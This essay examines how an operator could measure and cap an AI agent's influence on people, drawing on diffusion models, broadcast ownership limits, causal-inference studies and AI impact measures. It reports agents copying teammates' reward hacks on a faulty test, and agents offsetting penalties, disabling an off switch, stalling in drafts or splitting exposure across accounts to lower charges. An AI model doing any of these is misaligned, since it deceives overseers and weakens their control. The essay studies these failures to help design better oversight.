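Suppose a message has one chance in a thousand of reaching a million people, and otherwise reaches nobody. Its expected spread is 1,000. A letter that is certain to reach all 1,000 members of the association has the same expected spread, so the operator would count both equally against the agent's limit. But the operator may care much more about preventing the agent from influencing a million people at once than about preventing it from sending a letter to a thousand members.

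The operator could instead deduct the actual spread from the agent's allowance. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the deduction would be zero. In the remaining case it would be a million, from an allowance of perhaps a few thousand, and the message would already be out. This method therefore fails the test of foresight. It also makes the deduction depend on luck, since two agents that send the same message could receive very different deductions.

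Rare cascades also make the simulation less reliable. With 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that the large cascade never appears. The estimated spread is then zero, and the message appears to have no influence. The standard error was five people only because nobody outside the association could hear the message.

A separate limit on large cascades would help. The operator might add up each message's chance of reaching more than 100,000 people and cap the total at 1% per year. A message with a one-in-a-thousand chance would use up a tenth of this. Adding the chances slightly overstates the risk that at least one message reaches that many people, which is the safer error. The agent could still aim for 99,000 people, and the operator would have to estimate very small probabilities well. But this rule would treat the two messages differently, unlike a limit based on the average.

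### Who the people are and what they do

Expected spread counts everyone equally, whether they are the treasurer or a new member. Kempe and colleagues also let each person have a weight that reflects how important it is for that person to become active. In their example, a publisher marketing textbooks to college teachers could weight each teacher by the number of students in the class. Diminishing returns still hold with these weights, so the greedy algorithm still works.

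A publisher can set the weights by counting students, but the association's operator would have to invent them. These weights would be exchange rates of the kind that Baldwin found missing in politics.

The modeler must also choose what "active" means. It could mean that a member has read a message, repeated it, agreed with it or voted accordingly. A joke that 500 members forward has a spread of 500 if the model counts forwards, and a letter that changes ten votes on the fee has a spread of 10 if it counts changed votes. A model of forwarding also counts a member who forwards the agent's argument to ridicule it as a success, although the agent has probably lost support.

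The models also lack a baseline, because they assume that nobody becomes active without seeds. Suppose the agent announces a new venue to all 1,000 members, and 700 of them would have heard about it anyway. The model gives a spread of 1,000, but the agent changed what only 300 people know. To measure influence as Dahl defines it, the operator would have to simulate the spread with and without the agent's message and subtract.

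### Legal limits on a broadcaster's reach

For decades, governments have limited how many people a broadcaster may reach, which requires deciding whom to count. The United States has counted the households that could watch an owner's stations, while Germany counts what viewers actually watch. Both rules set a maximum level of reach, not an allowance that is used up over time.

According to a court filing by Free Press, a media advocacy group, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began by limiting each owner to three television stations nationally in 1941 and gradually raised the limit to twelve. In 1985 it added a limit on reach, at 25% of the national audience. FCC (1996) explains that a station's reach included every household with a television in its market, whether or not the household watched that station.

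Congress later set the limit at 35%. After a 2002 review, the FCC decided to raise it to 45%, but in 2004 Congress told the commission to set it at 39%. According to a notice on govinfo, the US government's document site, Congress also excluded the limit from the FCC's regular reviews of its ownership rules.

Much of the argument since then has been about how to count households. When most people watched through an aerial, stations in the UHF band (channels 14 and up) had weaker signals than those in the VHF band, so the FCC counted only half of the households in a UHF station's market (Federal Register, 2016). A company that owned only UHF stations could therefore reach 78% of the country's households and still comply with a 39% limit.

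In 2016 the FCC abolished the UHF discount, concluding that it had outlived its purpose and now only undermined the limit (FCC 2016). The commission soon restored the discount, and Free Press challenged that decision in court as arbitrary. The broadcasters' trade association opposed any change to the UHF count as "a de facto lowering of the national cap" (NAB 2018). It had a point, since ending the discount doubles how much each UHF station counts toward the same 39% cap. The operator of an AI agent could likewise tighten or loosen a budget by changing the counting rules while keeping the total the same.

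Broadcasters also objected to counting potential viewers. NAB's *Comments of the National Association of Broadcasters* (2025) complained that the rule stopped them from "even potentially reaching" more than 39% of households, and that no other medium faced a similar limit.

In August 2026 the FCC voted 2–1 to repeal the limit. According to the Federal Register (2026), the repeal takes effect on January 11, 2027. The commission will then judge each deal that would have broken the limit on its merits, considering local service, competition and diversity of viewpoints. It argues that Congress told it in 2004 only to "modify its rules", and that the power to modify rules includes the power to change them again.

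Opponents think only Congress can remove the limit. In *Petition for Stay and Injunction Pending Judicial Review* (2026), the Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania and nine other cable associations argue that the repeal violates the 2004 law. Jacobson reported on December 1, in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* (2026), that the dispute had reached two federal appeals courts. The same day, Butts reported in *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule* (2026) that Free Press was leading a group that wants the repeal blocked.

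Germany's federal states set their limit in a joint media treaty, the *MStV* (Bavarian government text, Gesetze Bayern). The treaty allows a company to run any number of television channels unless this gives it dominant power over opinion. The law presumes such power when the company's channels average 30% of the national audience over a year. A share of 25% is enough if the company also dominates a related media market, or if its activities taken together give it as much influence as a 30% television audience share.

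For the 25% test, the German regulator also makes deductions from a company's audience share. It deducts two percentage points if the company's most-watched general channel carries certain windows of separate programming, and three more if the company also gives airtime to independent third parties. A company with 29% of the audience that does both counts as having 24%.

A company over the limit can't get licences for more channels. It can sell holdings, reduce its position in related markets or take steps to protect diversity of opinion. If the company and the regulator can't agree, the regulator revokes licences until the dominance ends, and pays no compensation.

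Gesetze Bayern's *MStV* requires audience shares to be measured through representative surveys of viewers aged three and over. The total includes the public broadcasters' German-language channels, and the share used is the average for the twelve months before the case began.

Under the American method, a company can work out its reach before it buys a station. The German method comes closer to measuring influence, since a channel that nobody watches adds nothing. But a company can cross the German threshold by making a popular programme, and the regulator finds out only afterwards, from the past year's figures. Applied to the association's agent, the American method would count everyone on the mailing list and the German method would count only those who read the letters, but neither would measure whether the letters changed anyone's mind.

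The 30% threshold still applies in 2026, but the states plan to replace it. They agreed on the main points of a new treaty in the Rundfunkkommission's *Eckpunkte Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrag (DMStV)* (2025). In September, taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported that the states also wanted to regulate providers of AI information systems. A draft followed in November. According to Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt*, it would cover television, radio, the press, online media, platforms and AI providers together, and would measure them by their advertising and sales revenue in Germany.

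The provisional threshold is €4 billion in revenue. The law would presume that a company above it has dominant power over opinion, though the company could try to prove otherwise. The law would still offer discounts, but in a new form. It would count only half the revenue of a broadcaster that gives airtime to third parties.

Georgios Gounalakis, who chairs the commission that now investigates media concentration, objects that revenue alone can't establish power over opinion. He would also consider things such as how a provider distributes its content and its target audience. He adds that the draft has no means of catching threats to diversity before a company becomes dominant. His first objection is especially relevant to AI providers, because a free chatbot could talk with millions of people while its revenue from advertising and sales stayed far below €4 billion.

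## What data can show about who influenced whom

Counting a letter's readers is much easier than finding out whether it changed what they did. Dahl's measure and the spread models both depend on probabilities that the association's operator has to estimate from data, but records of who knows whom and who did what can suggest influence where there is none.

### Friends who act alike

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives several reasons why Ian might jump off a bridge if his friend Joey does. Joey's example may inspire him. The two may have become friends because they both seek thrills, which is an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Or they may both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when jumping is safer than staying on the collapsing bridge. An observer sees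 two friends jump in all three cases, but stopping Joey would tend to stop Ian only in the first.

Similarity alone can look like strong influence. Suppose the association's members don't influence each other at all. Half work for small firms and oppose any fee rise with probability 0.8, and the other half work for large firms and oppose it with probability 0.2. Each member has one close friend, who works for the same kind of firm 90% of the time.

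If a member's friend opposed the last fee rise, the friend works for a small firm with probability 0.8. The member then also works for one with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and opposes the next rise with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. The other figures in the table come from the same kind of calculation.

| Chance of opposing the next rise | Friend opposed the last one | Friend supported the last one | Difference |
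|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 0.644 | 0.356 | 0.288 |
| Members who opposed the last rise themselves | 0.752 | 0.551 | 0.201 |
| Members who supported the last rise themselves | 0.449 | 0.248 | 0.201 |
| Small-firm members | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Large-firm members | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |

An operator who mistook 0.288 for influence would count more than a quarter of an extra vote against the agent for every member it won over, even though no member's vote affects a friend's. Comparing only members who voted the same way last time removes less than a third of this error. Comparing only members of the same kind of firm removes all of it, but the operator has to know that firm size matters and have data on it.

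Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unrecorded trait affects both who becomes friends and how people behave, observational data can't separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions. One proposed solution uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared event would affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on each other, and the asymmetry expected from influence still appeared in about 77% of 5,000 runs.

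The trait can also be something that nobody would think to record. In an example from *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), two students, Pat and Lee, become friends because both have recently been injured, and the injuries also change their weight. Anyone who didn't know about the injuries might conclude that weight gain is contagious.

An experiment on Facebook shows how large the error can be in practice. Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, studied 253 million users. For a small, random share of user-link pairs, Facebook withheld the story that a friend had shared the link. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, used this experiment to test the estimates they would have made without it. Users who saw the story shared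 the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% when Facebook withheld it, so seeing it made them 6.8 times as likely to share. A simple comparison with users who had no such story to see put the effect at 28.5 times.

Adjusting for age and gender hardly reduced the overestimate. Adjusting for how often each user had shared links from the same website brought it down to about 30%, and adding thousands of other measures of past behaviour brought it below 10%. Good records can therefore largely replace an experiment, at least for things people do often. Eckles and Bakshy warn that this may not work for rare or new behaviour. The association could learn a lot from members' past replies to reminders, but very little about how members would respond to a campaign to replace the board.

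### The reflection problem

The influence of a whole group on its members is even harder to observe. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), the economist Charles Manski asks whether a researcher who sees how people in a group behave can tell if the group's average behaviour affects each person's. He named this the reflection problem. In a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. Someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell from the movements alone whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person, or something else moved both.

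The simplest model in Manski's 1991 version of the paper shows why. For one branch of the association, it amounts to

Member's expected response = β × branch average + γ × z

Here z is the member's own circumstances, β is the strength of the branch's influence, and γ is the direct effect of the circumstances. Suppose a local employer cuts wages and this affects everyone in the branch equally, so z is the same for all of them. The branch average is then γz/(1 − β). If β is 0 and γ is 0.4, the average is 0.4z. If β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, the average is also 0.4z. The two branches would vote in exactly the same way, even though members influence each other only in the second.

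The value of β matters once the agent writes to the members. Suppose a letter directly adds 0.03 to each member's chance of supporting a motion. If β is 0, the total effect is 0.03. If β is 0.5, the rise in the average adds 0.015, that rise adds another 0.0075, and so on, for a total of 0.06. The letter should therefore count twice as much against the agent's limit in the second case, but the operator could not tell from any record of past votes which case applied.

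Manski shows that researchers can determine β from the data only if the traits that define the groups are related to the traits that drive behaviour, but not too closely. They must also know in advance which group people follow. If members follow others of the same age rather than others in their branch, the operator can't discover this from the votes.

### Experiments on people

Random assignment solves these problems because chance decides who gets a message, so neither friendship nor a wage cut can explain any difference in what people do afterwards. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports a test that randomly divided adult American Facebook users into three groups on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted"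 button. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder. The researchers checked public records to see whether 6.3 million of these users had voted.

The reminder with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, and the reminder without them had no measurable effect. The close friends of people who saw the pictures also voted more. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, with 15 million matched records (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

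| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout, in percentage points | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.06 to 0.72 | 0.03 to 0.44 |
| Effect of each close friend who got the message | 0.224 | 0.10 |
| Range that chance alone would produce | −0.181 to 0.174 | −0.09 to 0.07 |
| Close friends per person | about 10 | about 5 |
| Extra votes, direct | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra votes through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

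In both years, more of the extra votes came through friends than from the message itself, though the 2012 study used a stricter definition of a close friend. Bond and colleagues found no evidence that the average user's other 139 or so Facebook friends affected turnout. A spread model that gave every link the same probability would therefore be badly wrong.

The totals are much less certain than they look. In 2010 the effect per close friend was only slightly outside the range that chance would produce. If the estimate is about as noisy as that range suggests, the true effect could be from 0.05 to 0.40 points, and the number of votes gained through friends could be from about 60,000 to 500,000. The rates also differ between the two elections, with almost five indirect votes for each direct one in 2010 and two in 2012. An operator who counted both kinds would therefore deduct 5.7 votes for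 each person the message moved directly if they used the 2010 rate, and 3 if they used the 2012 rate.

Influence also depends on who sends a message and who receives it. Aral and Walker (2012), in *Identifying Influential and Susceptible Members of Social Networks*, studied a Facebook application for sharing opinions about films. When someone used the application, it automatically sent messages to a random selection of that person's friends. In 44 days, it sent 41,686 messages on behalf of 7,730 users, and 976 friends adopted it, about one for every 43 messages. This increased the number of users by 13%, a real but modest effect.

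In Aral and Walker's study of a film application, men's messages were 49% more influential than women's, and people over 31 were 51% more influential than people under 18. Both differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, but the study covered only one application. Each user's friends differed only by chance in how many messages they got, so a researcher using this method can estimate influence without mistaking shared taste for it. An operator could use the same method to find out whether the agent's letters work better on some members than on others.

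The longest of these experiments took place offline, among 24,702 people in 176 isolated villages in Honduras (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024, *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*). Selected households received 22 months of counselling on the health of mothers and children. The researchers randomly varied the share of households counselled in each village, from none to all. In some villages they chose the households at random, and in others they picked random people and then counselled a friend of each.

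They measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices. The counselling clearly changed 33 of these among people who received it and 18 among people who didn't. Some effects reached friends of friends. Knowledge spread more easily than practices, and whatever counselled households adopted more easily also spread further. For example, 29.5% of people in villages without counselling knew that babies should have only breast milk for six months, compared with 50.7% where every household had counselling.

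Choosing friends was more efficient than choosing at random for 34 of the 117 outcomes, reducing the share of households that needed counselling by an average of 7.4 percentage points (95% interval 5.1 to 9.7). After adjusting for which households had actually received most of their visits, the reduction was 2.9 points, though it applied to 93 outcomes. These estimates are fairly precise, but they compare two ways of choosing households. They don't measure how many neighbours one counselled household influenced, which would be needed to set a charge.

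### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Researchers can learn much more about influence when the recipient is another AI agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

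When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, each agent could read a file showing the code its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted this file and changed one feature at a time, such as the number of accepted cheats.

| Model | No cheats in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
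| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These are direct estimates of Dahl's M. The first cheat has an M of 0.52, 0.77 or 0.41, depending on the model, and the next two cheats together add at most 0.10. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

Copying depended on the label as well as the code. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated, so rejecting bad work doesn't undo its influence on agents that have already read it.

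Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share was 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

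The gap between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence of copying than the planted files, because chance didn't decide which agents had cheating neighbours once the cheating began to spread. Vaid assigned the neighbours, so homophily can't explain the gap. But cheating neighbours were more common in later rounds, and perhaps on problems that tempted every agent in the network. The planted files show that copying is strong enough to explain much of the gap.

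Experiments like these are possible because an experimenter can run an agent twice from the same model, instructions and files, changing only one message. The same can't be done with a person who has already read a letter. The experimenter can also choose the agent's contacts and has a record of everything it reads. The agent's answers still vary from run to run, so the experimenter has to repeat the runs to separate the message's effect from chance.

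For example, suppose the association's agent is about to send a note to a bookkeeping agent that approves payments. Before the note goes out, the operator could run a copy of the bookkeeping agent 84 times with the note and 84 times without it. If the copy approves the payment in 60 runs with the note and 30 without, M is 0.36, give or take 0.14. With a thousand runs of each kind, the margin would be about 0.04.

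The estimate holds only for the setting in which the operator made it. In Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty file cheated. A new model or a small change in wording could therefore make an earlier M useless, and the operator would have to repeat the runs. If the bookkeeping agent passes its recommendation to the treasurer, the operator can rerun the agent but not the treasurer.

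### Withholding some letters at random

Before a letter goes out, the operator can at best estimate its influence on people from the average effect of similar past letters. This might work for attendance reminders, which are much alike, but it would be little more than a guess for a letter on a new subject. The average also can't show how a particular member will respond.

To get those averages, the operator could copy Facebook's method and withhold some letters at random. The agent would write each letter and choose the recipients, and then a separate system would randomly hold back a tenth of the copies. Because the draw comes after the agent's choice, members who get the letter and members who don't are equally likely to have agreed beforehand, even if the agent writes mostly to people who already agree.

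Suppose a letter to all 1,000 members raises the chance of a yes vote from 0.30 to 0.36, and the system withholds 100 copies. The letter adds 54 yes votes among the 900 members who receive it, but the margin of error is 86 votes either way, so the operator can learn almost nothing from one letter. If the agent sends forty such letters in a year and the system draws a new tenth of the members to exclude each time, the operator can pool the results. The total is then 2,160 votes, give or take about 540. The operator would know reasonably well how much influence the agent had over the year, but not which letters or members accounted for it.

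Withholding a message from a larger group would give a more precise estimate of its influence, but more people would miss the message. In the 2012 Facebook experiment, only 1% of users got no form of the message. Before any adjustment for past voting, the estimated effect was 0.17 points with an interval from −0.05 to 0.40, so the researchers couldn't rule out zero even with 15 million records. Withholding the message from half of the users would have cut the margin from about 0.22 points to 0.04. But at the effect that Jones and colleagues finally estimated, the message would then have directly produced about 18,000 fewer votes among the matched users. In the association, members in the withheld tenth might miss a deadline or a meeting. The operator could exempt notices that members have a right to receive, but then it couldn't measure the influence of those notices.

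Withholding also misses influence that spreads through friends. If members who don't get the letter hear about it from those who do, their votes change too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Suppose hearing about the letter moves them from 0.30 to 0.33. The operator would then measure an effect of 0.03 on the readers when the true effect is 0.06, and would miss the effect on members who only heard about it. Airoldi and Christakis avoided this by comparing whole villages, and the operator could likewise withhold a letter from whole branches, but the estimate would be less precise because the association has only ten branches, compared with their 176 villages.

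Varying how many of a person's friends get a letter could help the operator choose between the cascade and threshold models of how influence spreads. Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, used a similar design to test whether people need to hear from more than one source. They chose at random whether to encourage one or two of a person's friends to share a coupon for a mobile data product.

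All of these methods also require the operator to see the response. American voting records show whether a person voted, but not for whom. If the association votes by secret ballot, the operator can measure a letter's effect on turnout but would have to ask members how they voted, and some would refuse or misremember. Other actions happen only once, so the operator has nothing to compare them with. For example, the association's only treasurer will decide once whether to sign a particular contract. If the agent sends the treasurer a memo about it, the operator can't observe what the treasurer would have decided without the memo.

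## Turning a measure into a charge

Even if the operator could estimate the probability of any response under any conditions, including what the treasurer would have done without the memo, it would still need rules for turning those probabilities into charges. Influence is a change from what would have happened otherwise, and "otherwise" can mean several things. An effect may also build up over several messages, be caused by two agents, or reverse an earlier effect.

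AI safety researchers faced several of these questions while designing *impact measures*, which penalise an AI for changing the world more than its task requires.

### Compared with what?

Armstrong and Levinstein compared the world with the AI to a world in which it never came on. To make the second world possible, they imagined sending the start signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. The AI then maximises

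U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R is its impact and μ sets how much impact matters. One version of R describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and takes the AI's largest effect on the probability of any combination of them. Only predictable effects count. If the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and this happens to swing a close election, its impact is still low, because nobody could have foreseen the result.

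A simpler baseline is the world as it was at the start, but then the agent is charged for changes that other people make. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer while the agent runs an unrelated errand. Under two of the three penalties they tried with this baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it. Similarly, if the association's operator compared members' opinions with those they held in January, the agent could lower its charge by talking members out of views they had since reached on their own.

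The never-switched-on baseline avoids this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the penalty continues as long as the vase is intact. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

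*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by breaking it afterwards. The penalty adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, so it measures changes in the agent's power more than its influence on people. The goals can be random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in the paper's simulations. The full design passed all five tests, but a version with the never-switched-on baseline failed the test for offsetting.

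Delayed effects are hard to penalize when the measure compares only single actions. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent has two time steps in which to disable its off switch. If it disables the switch at once, the penalty is only 1, because an agent that waited one step could still disable it at the next. If disabling the switch were compared with being off, the penalty would be 250 at the discount rate they used. The remedy is to simulate what follows each action if the agent then does nothing, but a simulation that stops at a fixed time misses any later effects. If the association's operator checked only how a letter affected the June vote, the agent could write letters that change votes in September.

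Even if a simulation catches the delayed effect, the agent may have no reason to prevent it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. The paper therefore recommends running the baseline from the beginning and relying on the task's reward to show which effects the agent should leave in place.

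Since 2025, researchers have also used a specified cautious action as the baseline. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) describes a scheme for insuring AI agents that compares each action with a safe default, the least committing action that serves the same intent. The default for sending an email, for example, is saving a draft. The contract fixes the defaults in advance, so nobody can choose one after seeing the charge.

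Three cases from the association show how the baselines differ. In the first, the agent gives members the wrong date for a vote, and forty who would have voted will miss it unless the agent sends a correction. In the second, the agent's task is to persuade thirty members to renew who would otherwise have left. In the third, the agent holds back a proposal for an audit that the meeting would otherwise have discussed with probability 0.6, and the safe default is to forward proposals unchanged. The table assumes that the operator charges for the size of every change in either direction.

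| What the agent does | Never switched on | This action omitted | Fixed safe default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong date and leaves it | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Gives the wrong date and corrects it | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Wins thirty renewals | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wins thirty renewals, then drives the members out | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Sits on the proposal | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The never-switched-on baseline is the only one that rewards the correction, but it also rewards driving out the members who renewed. If the baseline is omitting the action, the agent is never charged for failing to act on a proposal. The safe default allows a charge for that and doesn't reward the agent for driving members out, so it seems the best of the three for an agent with defined duties, though the operator would have to treat corrections separately.

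An agent can also exploit the safe default by delaying. If the default for every email is a saved draft, the agent can leave a reminder in the drafts folder until the deadline has passed and incur no charge. The operator therefore needs to specify a default for each kind of action. Krakovna and colleagues warn against choosing defaults carelessly. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so an agent measured against that default would incur no charge for spilling coffee in the car. Their 2020 paper leaves open how to choose the default.

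Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, build on Turner and colleagues' penalty. Several overseers, such as smaller AI models, score both the proposed action and a cautious default, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. The weight on the penalty then adjusts itself:

new weight = old weight + η × (harm − α)

Here harm is a number from 0 to 1 observed after the action, α is the target average, and η is the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.05, one fully harmful action raises the weight as much as nineteen harmless ones lower it. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, harm occurred at close to the target rate. But the method controls the long-run average of harm rather than the total, so the agent has no fixed budget to use up. It may also let an agent lower the weight by taking many harmless actions before a harmful one.

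### Cutting one action into several

As with Dahl's measure, an agent can't lower its total charge by splitting a message into several if the operator measures each one from the probability reached after the previous one. Suppose three messages raise the chance that the treasurer approves a contract from 0.1 to 0.4, then to 0.7, then to 0.9. The charges are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8, the same as the charge for a single message that raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.9. If the operator measured every message from the original 0.1, the charges would add up to 1.7.

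Chen proves a general version of this for insurance. The basic charge, or toll, for an action is

toll = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss under the safe default)

The function ρ turns a range of possible losses into one cautious figure. One option Chen suggests is ρ = (1/γ) × ln(average of e^(γ × loss)), where a larger γ means more caution. If a payment has a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000, the average loss is $1,000. With γ at 0.1 per thousand dollars, ρ is about $1,590. If saving a draft instead risks nothing, the toll for making the payment is also about $1,590.

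For the no-splitting theorem, Chen groups actions into an "underwriting boundary", for example all payments by one company in one currency over a set period. Let E be the total exposure built up inside the boundary, and let Φ(E) be the total toll for that exposure. An action that raises the exposure from E to E + e costs Φ(E + e) − Φ(E). When these differences are added up, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

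total toll = Φ(final exposure) − Φ(starting exposure)

For example, let Φ(E) = E². The charge for one action with an exposure of 10 is 100. The charges for ten actions with an exposure of 1 each are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also add up to 100.

The theorem fixes the total charge but not how it is divided among the agent's actions. If Φ were a power index, nearly all of the charge could fall on the last two votes the agent collected. The theorem also assumes that past actions affect future losses only through the total exposure. Persuasion can violate this assumption, as in Oberman's model of advice, where fifty messages that change nothing make the next one far more effective.

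A more practical limit is that the theorem covers only one boundary. If the agent splits an exposure of 10 equally between two accounts with separate boundaries, its total charge is 25 + 25 = 50 instead of 100. Chen states that the theorem doesn't prevent splitting exposure across sessions, companies or proxy agents.

A follow-up paper, *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), adds up the exposure of all accounts under common control and charges for the total. Chen proves that routing an action through several accounts then does not reduce the charge. But the proof assumes that the insurer can see who controls each account and that nobody can escape the total by creating proxy agents, which is hard for an operator to ensure when accounts may be hidden.

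### A guarantee that the budget holds

In Chen's scheme, a gate estimates an upper limit on each action's toll before the agent acts. If that limit fits within the remaining budget, the gate allows the action and deducts it from the budget. Otherwise the gate blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or refers the decision to a human. Chen's companion paper *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes the budget as reserve capital that runs down as the agent uses its authority.

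The gate never deducts more than the starting budget in total, so if no true toll exceeds its estimate, the true tolls can't add up to more than the budget either. If all the estimates are high enough with probability 1 − δ, the budget guarantee holds with at least that probability.

The scheme charges for loss, so it would miss most of the association's problem. A letter that wins sixty votes for a higher fee may cause no loss that the insurer covers, while an ordinary bill payment uses up the budget. But the bookkeeping works for any charge that can't be negative, so the operator could replace the toll with the size of the change in a member's response, as long as it had reliable upper estimates of that change.

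Such estimates would lead to high charges. In the earlier example, an experiment on the whole association measured a letter's effect as 0.06, with a margin of error of 0.06. The upper estimate is therefore 0.12, and the charge for writing to all 1,000 members is 120 votes, more than the agent's yearly allowance of 100. The operator would have to charge about 150 votes per letter to be 95% sure that the estimates for forty such letters were all high enough.

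Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that caution similarly left much of the limit unused in their simulated purchasing fleet. They charged each order 52% of its price, a loss that only one order in twenty would exceed, although the average loss was 25%. When the ledger was full, the company's actual exposure was therefore only about 48% of its limit. Stopping all agents only once observed losses reached the limit was worse, because losses exceeded the limit by 3% when information was instant and reached 2.2 times the limit when information was late.

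The guarantee is also weaker if the agent can see the charges. Suppose 20 letters would each win 60 votes, but random error makes the operator's estimates range from 40 to 80. An agent that always picks the letter with the lowest charge is charged 40 for winning 60 votes. Chen acknowledges that standard methods for calculating upper estimates generally fail when an agent's choices depend on those estimates, and that the operator would need methods designed for this case.

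### Two agents, one effect

Two agents may each send the treasurer a message that would, on its own, raise the chance of approval from 0.1 to 0.9. Removing either message would then leave the chance at 0.9. An operator who charges each agent for the difference its own message made would therefore charge both agents zero, even though the messages together raised the chance by 0.8.

The operator could instead charge each agent for what it would have achieved alone, but this fails when the messages work only in combination. Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use such a case to get useful work out of AIs that avoid having an impact. Two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, and each supplies one of the two coordinates. Each is designed to measure its impact as though the other were off, in which case the laser would miss anyway. Both therefore count as having a low impact, even though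 together they deflect the asteroid. A harmful joint effect could escape charges in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together.

Lloyd Shapley's method, the basis of the Shapley–Shubik index, charges each agent the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the agents could have acted. In the first example, whichever agent goes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each agent's charge is 0.4.

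| How the messages combine | Effect of each alone | Effect of each, given the other | Shapley charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Only both together work | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| They partly overlap | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.55 and 0.25 |

The joint effect is 0.8 in every row, and only the Shapley charges always add up to it. Chen's scheme would allow this kind of division, since Chen doesn't present the toll as the only valid way to divide a risk.

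The division requires the operator to know every agent involved and to estimate the effect of every combination of them. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, which the operator could test on an AI recipient but not on the treasurer. The operator would also have to count copies of one agent as a single player, because copies change everyone's shares.

If all the agents draw on one account, the operator can deduct 0.8 once, whatever order the messages arrive in, and doesn't need to divide the effect. Division matters when each agent also has its own allowance. Charging in order of arrival would then give each agent a reason to wait for the other to go first, as with the seeds in a cascade, where the later letter often has a smaller charge.

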